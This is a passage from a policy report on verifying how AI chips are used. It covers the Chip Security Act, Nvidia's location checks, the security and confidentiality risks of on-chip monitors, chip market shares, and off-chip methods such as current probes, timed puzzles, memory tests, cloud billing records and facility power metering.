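Nvidia's representatives apparently did not share this doubt about feasibility. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that they had answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Foster advocates for the bill, so his account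 needs some caution, but Nvidia had already demonstrated a location feature in 2025, and within three weeks of the interview it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence abroad.

Location checks also appear to be cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software solution would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer gives a higher IAPS estimate for the servers alone, with 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Using existing cloud servers might close much of the gap between the two estimates, since a demonstration on H100s used Google's. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found location checks by signal to be the cheapest of the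 methods it compared.

The bill's original deadline of 180 days was tight, however. IAPS thought a firmware rollout could take as little as six months, which would have used all of that time, and major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. A one-year deadline and a rule against reading the act as requiring new hardware answer much of this objection.

SIA's wording is a better description of workload reporting. No manufacturer sells a chip that signs its own workload readings, nobody has tested a classifier on a run across many machines, and on-chip operation counting was at the research stage according to Ansari's survey. If a government passed a workload mandate with a one-year deadline, the manufacturer would probably either fail to comply or submit a report that contained little. Foster's account is about location and is not evidence that Nvidia thinks workload reporting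 would be as easy.

In 2025 Nvidia summed up its security position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued against the original bill, warning that an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking feature could locate, or perhaps disable, the same chips in American government and military systems. The concern about disabling chips had a basis in the original bill, which told Commerce to study ways of modifying smuggled chips, but the June version does not include that study.

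The center's historical example is the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip from the US National Security Agency that gave the government a way to decrypt conversations. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data field that gave the government access, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. The checksum had just 65,536 possible values, so a computer could find a valid forgery by trial and error. The chip would then appear to comply while the government was locked out. The center instead describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access. For a reporting mandate, forgery is at least as worrying as a break-in, since operators could forge their reports in a similar way.

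A more recent case supports the center's general point. In 2024 American officials said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into US telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. The law requires telephone companies to have systems for these requests. A database of workload reports from every AI company would also be an attractive target, so the reports would need protection at the regulator as well as on the chip.

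A monitor that only sends readings is much less dangerous than one that accepts commands. But even a send-only monitor has to run code in the chip's privileged firmware, and an attacker who took control of that code could do more than read power levels. Nvidia already accepts some risk of this kind by running remote attestation.

Customer confidentiality is a minor issue for location checks, which do not access the data on the chip, but a serious one for workload reports, because power readings can reveal a company's traffic and the size of its models. The June version would require Commerce to prioritise confidentiality when strengthening the mechanisms, and to explain how its rules would work in countries with strict data laws. These requirements are reasonable for location data, but a workload mandate would have to specify who could see the readings, for how long and for what purpose.

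### Foreign buyers and China's questions

China acted on such suspicions before the Chip Security Act had passed a committee. In late July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese officials then reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20.

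Security may not have been the only motive. China wants its companies to use Chinese chips, and an American tracking bill gave Chinese officials a good reason to steer buyers away from Nvidia. Nvidia could do little to disprove the security concerns, since attestation does not reassure a customer who distrusts Nvidia's firmware.

Buyers in friendlier countries could have similar concerns. Suppose the United States required every Nvidia chip to send signed workload reports to Washington. A government in Europe or the Gulf that trained models on those chips would give a foreign agency a record of when it trained them and roughly how much computing it used. Even if the rule applied only to chips in the United States, a foreign buyer could not easily check that the monitor was off, because the firmware is closed. The US government could also change the rule later.

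Another state could then demand its own monitor, and a manufacturer might face contradictory orders, such as one government requiring reports that another prohibits. Writing separate firmware for each market would avoid this, but developers could then escape monitoring by renting unmonitored chips abroad. Sending reports to the country where the chips are located would be more acceptable to buyers, and governments could agree to share totals, but the manufacturer's home state would have to trust that country's regulator.

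Lost sales would probably cost Nvidia far more than engineering would. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. A 1% fall in those sales would cost $24 million a quarter, about twice the highest estimate for running the landmark servers for a year. But Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and other American restrictions already limit what it can sell there. Any further losses would therefore come mainly from countries that could choose between Nvidia and a Chinese supplier such as Huawei, whose chips Transformer judged far behind in 2025.

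Verification might also increase sales. Under the June version, Commerce's recommendations to Congress include any changes that would let companies export chips with security mechanisms to more countries. Cotton and Huizenga argued in their letter that anti-diversion methods could open new markets. A government could offer a similar incentive for workload reporting by granting faster or larger export licences to manufacturers whose chips report their workloads. This would appeal to Nvidia only as long as the government was willing to refuse licences for chips that did not report.

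### One dominant manufacturer

Because a few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, a government may be able to cover most of the market by dealing with only those firms. Once Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, it could impose the requirement on cloud companies in many countries with one announcement. A regulator that had to persuade each company separately would have needed years.

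The same concentration gives the manufacturer bargaining power. If a hundred companies made comparable chips, a regulator could ban the ones that refused to report, and customers would buy from the others. Banning Nvidia's chips would seriously damage a government's own AI industry, so a threat to ban them is not very credible. Fines and refused export licences are more credible threats because they hurt the company without taking chips away from domestic customers.

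A dominant manufacturer also has information that lawmakers lack. Congress debated for about 18 months whether tracking was possible, while Nvidia, the company best able to answer, gave no public answer. Nvidia had a reason to stay quiet, because admitting that a mechanism is easy would make it harder to oppose.

In 2025 Nvidia also led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. Nvidia also consulted Alibaba and ByteDance, two large Chinese technology companies, about proposed US licence requirements for its H200 chip, according to *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (Seattle Chinese Times, 2026). It is unclear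 whether their suggestions affected the final requirements.

On the evidence so far, the manufacturer seems able to delay and weaken a mandate, but probably not to block it. The Chip Security Act took almost 19 months to reach the final defence bill, and in that time it gained a longer deadline and lost its study of workload verification. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, which is plausible but unproven. Nvidia made its largest concession, a tool it already had, in the middle of a scandal. In early October, before the scandal, it had told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion of controlled products was insignificant.

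This suggests that governments can get a manufacturer to do cheap and familiar things under enough political pressure. Workload reporting is neither cheap nor familiar, so the manufacturer would have a much stronger case for asking for more time. A government would need its own engineers, with access to chips and documentation, to judge whether the manufacturer was telling the truth about what was feasible. Without them, only the manufacturer would know what it could deliver when the two negotiated the content of the mandate.

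Foster plans to introduce a tougher bill in 2027, according to Infobae. It would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Audits could not replace firmware under such a rule, as they could under the Chip Security Act, so the manufacturer would have to take part.

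## Chips whose makers do not cooperate, and what can be measured without them

A firmware mandate covers only chips whose manufacturer signs the monitor. Even if Nvidia agreed and did the work well, the mandate would miss chips already in use whose owners don't install the new firmware, Chinese chips such as Huawei's, and chips that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves.

### Who makes the world's AI computing power

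Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean anything, so researchers at Epoch AI convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of H100. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses this unit for shipments in the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
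| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

A monitor signed by Nvidia and AMD would have covered about 70% of that quarter's new computing power. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the largest part of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the previous quarter's figure, and that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, total third-quarter shipments would have been about 9 million H100-equivalents, and Google's share would still have been about 22%.

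Nvidia and AMD's share of AI chips could fall. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) reports J.P. Morgan's count, in gigawatts, of the computing deals that large AI labs have announced for 2026 and later. Nvidia accounts for 28% of the capacity and AMD for 18%. Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and custom chips developed with Broadcom make up just over half. The count covers announcements by a few labs rather than installed machines, so it is a weak guide to the whole market. But those labs are the most likely to train models above the thresholds.

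### Chips already sold

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia says it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI expects such chips to last three to six years, so many of the Hoppers should still be working in 2028, and some in 2031.

Chips sold before a mandate would quickly become a smaller share of total computing power. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch's data, reports that the combined peak computing power of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If that growth continued, the older chips would make up about 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. But someone hiding a training run needs only enough chips for that run. For example, 100,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and Nvidia has sold 40 times that many Hoppers.

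A firmware update could bring some of these chips into the system, but only if the operator installs it. An operator who keeps an H100's old driver also keeps the old firmware that comes with it, which still has a valid Nvidia signature. Chips that never connect to the internet get an update only if someone physically brings it to the site. A regulator could treat a chip with old firmware as non-compliant if it knew the chip existed.

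The A100 is a harder case because it is older than Nvidia's attestation features. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's sales table add up to about 900,000 A100s shipped in 2022 and 2023, or roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents.

### Chinese chips

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Huawei overtook Nvidia that year as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, because tighter American controls had stopped official Nvidia exports.

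The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing power and would raise China's share of the world total to roughly 9%.

An American mandate would not bind Huawei, so only the Chinese government could make it sign a monitor. The smuggled chips are Nvidia's, but those smuggled before a mandate would lack the monitor, and smugglers can keep later ones off the network. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about one in seven of the estimated 660,000 smuggled chips for a month. These chips are probably spread among many buyers, which makes a run that large difficult.

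None of these ownership figures include the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A mandate would cover those chips if the manufacturer and the host country took part.

### Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Epoch AI attributes almost 4 million of those H100-equivalents to Google's TPUs, about a fifth of the world total. Google DeepMind uses TPUs to train and run its models. Google designs the overall architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from the factory.

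Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that all the major hyperscalers (the largest data-centre companies) now design AI chips. Meta's and Microsoft's chips are still far fewer than Google's and Amazon's, according to Epoch AI. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has also started shipping OpenAI's first chip.

These chips are legally easier to reach than Huawei's because their designers are American companies that Congress could order to add a monitor. The monitor's reports would be hard to trust, though. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, it also designs the chips, controls their firmware and runs the building, so a report it signed would be about as trustworthy as a declaration from its lawyers. Volkswagen was in a similar position when it wrote the software that regulators were testing.

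When a developer uses another company's chips, there is at least a second party between the developer and the report. This is starting to be true of some TPUs. According to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*, Google rents them out, sells them for customers' own data centres, and sells them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says Anthropic committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting the rest. For the 400,000, Google would be the manufacturer and Anthropic the operator, as with Nvidia and its customers. Because Google now sells TPUs, a regulator might also be able to obtain some and test them.

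### A current probe on one chip

A regulator that can't put a monitor inside a chip can clip a sensor to the chip's power cable. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the September study by Gargiulo and Kulp, tested this on one Nvidia H200. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the changing magnetic field around a wire, to the chip's supply cable and sampled its signal 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. Their classifier had only this signal, while the on-chip classifier had nine readings, but the signal was far more detailed.

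Of the 930 genuine recordings, 250 were of 25 jobs unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers or leaving the chip idle, with ten recordings per job. The other 680 were of 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. A random forest first decided whether a recording was AI work, and then whether it was training or inference.

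Gargiulo and Kulp's method labelled 97% of recordings correctly, including those of models it had not been trained on. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The clearest sign of training was the weight update. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's current fluctuates less than in the forward and backward passes. Almost all the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second. Accuracy was still 94.6% when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings a second, so a practical sensor could be much simpler than their laboratory equipment.

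They also recorded 680 runs of training disguised in four ways. The table gives the share of disguised runs that the classifier detected, after they had trained it on the other three disguises but not on the one being tested:

| Disguise | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Three of the four | At least 99% |
| The hardest | 48–88% |
| The hardest, with an extra detection rule | At least 98% |

Gargiulo and Kulp designed the extra rule after seeing how the hardest disguise worked, so the last figure is weak evidence of how the rule would perform against a disguise nobody has thought of yet. They describe their four disguises as a limited set.

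The genuine recordings were also easier to classify than real data-centre work would be. The inference recordings covered the processing of whole batches of text at once, but not the generation of answers, which takes up much of a chatbot's time. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, but a single step in a large run can take up to ten seconds, so a five-second recording might miss the update. Longer recordings would fix this.

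The probe doesn't measure steady current, so it can't check the average power a chip reports, but it could check the workload label. If a TPU's firmware reported inference for a week and a probe on the same chip detected weight updates, the regulator would have evidence, independent of Google, that the report was false. This isn't possible yet because the classifier would first need sample recordings from TPUs.

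### How many probes a data centre would need

An operator who hid a run on 10% of a building's chips would be hard to catch with one probe but fairly easy with a few dozen. By the same reasoning as for random inspections, n randomly placed probes that each detect training with probability d will find a run on a share s of the chips with probability:

1 − (1 − s × d)^n

If s is 10% and d is 100%, 29 probes give a 95% chance of at least one detection. If d is 48%, the lowest detection rate for the hardest disguise, it takes 61 probes. The number of probes needed depends on the share of chips, not the total, so 61 would be enough for 10,000 chips or 100,000.

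This works only if the operator doesn't know which chips the regulator is watching. A clamp on a cable is easy to notice, and an operator who saw one could give that chip only permitted work. Inspectors could get around this by fitting identical housings to every chip and recording from a few chosen at random, but they would have to pay for all the housings. More probes would also produce more false alarms.

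Access to the supply cable is another obstacle. The H200 version in the experiment is a separate card with its own cable. Most Blackwell chips come in racks of 72, with the chips mounted on shared boards, so inspectors would need another place to attach the sensor.

### Timed puzzles

A regulator can also test a chip by giving it a task. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, published in February 2026, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues assume that neither the chip nor its host can be trusted. They send the chip a puzzle whose answer it could not have computed in advance and time the response, which takes longer if the chip is busy with other work.

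They tried three kinds of puzzle:

- **Search.** The chip looks for a number whose hash falls below a target, and can do so only by trying many. If one number in 8,192 works, it needs 8,192 tries on average.
- **Delay.** The chip squares a very large number about a million times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processing units don't make a single puzzle faster.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The chip multiplies two tables of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers, which occupies its tensor cores.

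The regulator's computer has to check answers with far less work than the chip did to produce them. A search answer takes one hash to check. For the multiplication, the regulator can use Freivalds' algorithm. If the chip returns C as the product A × B, the regulator picks a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. A wrong answer passes this check with a probability of at most one half. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, which lowers that probability to at most 1 in 32. The multiplication takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, more than 2,000 times as many as the five checks, which take about 3 × 10^10.

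All three puzzles ran noticeably slower when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally slowed them more. The delay puzzle's times varied least. Search times vary so much by chance that the regulator would need roughly 400 puzzles to detect a 10% slowdown reliably, by a standard estimate.

The puzzles measure how much of the chip is free. They could confirm that chips an operator declares idle really are idle, which would help a regulator trying to account for every chip-hour. They can't distinguish training from inference, because both slow the answer.

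### The memory test

The fourth test uses memory instead of speed. The regulator fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data that the operator can't compress. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, the regulator asks for a hash that depends on that data and on a fresh random number. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to free memory, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer than if they were still on the chip.

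A chip that keeps passing the test has only about 20 gigabytes of memory left for other work. When Monfared and colleagues loaded a 72-billion-parameter model, part of the regulator's data spilled into the host's memory and the answers slowed visibly. The delay was still detectable when they ran the test over a network.

Monfared and colleagues compared the tests' effects on power use and model output over ten minutes, with a language model running throughout. The search, delay and multiplication puzzles raised power use when run continuously, and the search and delay puzzles also noticeably cut the number of tokens the model produced. The memory test used almost no extra power and barely slowed the model, as long as the model fitted in the remaining memory. A company serving a large model could not spare the three-quarters of each chip's memory that the test occupies, so it suits idle chips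 and chips restricted to small models.

Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for a suspicious delay and measured no false-positive or false-negative rates. The AI models they ran alongside the puzzles were answering prompts, not training. They also acknowledge that another chip of the same type could respond instead, because their fingerprint identifies only the type of chip. An operator could therefore keep a few idle H100s to respond in place of thousands of busy ones. Testing every chip at the same moment would make this much more expensive, since the operator would need an idle chip for each busy one.

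### Cloud companies' records

Cloud companies already know from their billing records who rents their chips, how many and for how long. These records could cover much of the world's AI computing power. The five largest American data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic got almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, so a government that wanted to know how many chips those two developers used could have learned most of it from a few companies.

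Rental records are most useful for showing that a customer could not have crossed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP with the chips it rented. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 at 90% utilisation, the top of the plausible range, needs about 3.1 million hours to perform that much computation, equivalent to about 4,300 chips running for a month. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that leading labs now widely train in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100's peak speed is about twice as high. The records therefore rule out a crossing only if the customer rented fewer than about 1.6 million H100-hours.

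Above that figure, a training run and a busy chatbot look the same in the records. The records also cover only part of the customer's activity. Google's records would include the TPUs Anthropic rents, but would not have to include the 400,000 it agreed to buy. More developers may move work outside such records. According to CRN, Broadcom says it and two finance firms will enable more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

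Customers can also hide behind other companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using computing power without a rule that makes cloud companies identify their customers. Such a rule would help identify customers who rent through intermediaries, but it would not help with Google's or Meta's own work, because there is no outside customer or bill when, for example, Google trains a model on its own TPUs.

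### Facility power

Every large data centre needs a lot of electricity, whoever made its chips. Epoch AI estimates that a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling use the rest. A building with 100,000 H100s would therefore need about 140 megawatts. Researchers already use this relationship to estimate capacity. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts OpenAI's annual power figures into computing power.

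The conversion depends on knowing which chips are in the building. Using the speeds and power ratings in Epoch AI's table, a 100-megawatt site could contain:

| If all the chips are | Rated power per chip | H100-equivalents at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 39,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 700 W | 55,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 71,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 W | 122,000 |

The highest figure is three times the lowest. Newer chips do even more computation per watt, so a regulator that assumed an old chip would underestimate how much computing the building could do.

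A site meter can also show that the chips are idle. On H100s at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 97 gigawatt-hours, including the building's other equipment. An operator that used a small fraction of that in a year could hardly have completed such a run on H100s. But high consumption is normal for a busy inference service, so it would not be evidence of training. A fast meter might detect the deep, regular power swings of a large run, unless the operator smooths them for the grid's benefit. On a site with many jobs, the swings would also be mixed with the power use of the other jobs.

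A utility company's meter is the only source of data that the operator doesn't control. It loses this advantage if the site generates its own electricity.

### Who has to grant access

| Method | Who must agree, or be compelled | Cost | Largest published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe | The operator, who must let inspectors open servers and probably keep equipment on site | No published price per chip | One H200 |
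| Timed puzzles | The operator, who must run them and connect the chip to the regulator | Extra power, memory and lost speed on each chip; no published price | Single chips (T4 and H100) |
| Memory test | The operator, as above | 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory | One H100 |
| Cloud records | The cloud company | Mostly staff time; no published price per site | Whole clusters for billing; untested for finding undeclared training |
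| Site power | The utility, or the operator if it generates its own | Small where a meter exists; no published price per site | Whole sites, for estimating capacity only |

Probes are the only method here that has separated training from inference, so their cost matters most. If a sensor cost $500 installed, it would add 2% to the price of a $25,000 H100, and fitting one to every chip in a cluster of 100,000 would cost $50 million. Staff could cost more, because Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would have to monitor continuously on site. At 38,000 readings a second and two bytes per reading, the probe on each chip would also produce about 2,000 times as much data as the nine basic readings, so the classifier would have to be near the chip.

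None of these methods needs the manufacturer's signature, but most depend on the operator's cooperation. An operator can refuse entry, disconnect the puzzle server or move a hidden job to a building that the inspectors don't know about. A legal right of inspection deals with refusal, but not with unknown buildings. To find those buildings, the regulator still needs a register of chips, and the manufacturer has the best sales records.

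A regulator has to know how fast a healthy chip solves a puzzle, and what training looks like on it, before it can recognise anything unusual. It can buy Nvidia chips and take these measurements itself. For a chip that Google or Amazon keeps entirely in its own buildings, it would have to get them from the company it is monitoring. The puzzles in Monfared and colleagues' tests also depend on Nvidia's programming tools, so someone would have to rewrite them for other designs.

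How much this trade is worth depends on which chips are involved:

- **Older Nvidia chips in known data centres.** Inspection rights would help a great deal. The operator and the manufacturer are separate companies, reference chips are easy to buy, and a domestic law could require access.
- **In-house chips in the United States.** Congress could require access here too. Outside measurement is more valuable than for any other group, since it would be the only evidence that doesn't come from the company itself. It is also the least developed, because neither experiment included a TPU or a Trainium chip.
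- **Smuggled chips.** There is no cooperative operator to ask, and the regulator usually doesn't know the address.
- **Huawei chips in China.** Inspectors could enter only with the Chinese government's consent, presumably under a treaty that gave China similar rights in return.

Without such a treaty, outsiders can still estimate the size of some Chinese sites. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. From such an estimate, outsiders can work out an upper limit on the size of a training run the site could complete, but they cannot tell whether the chips are training a model or answering questions.
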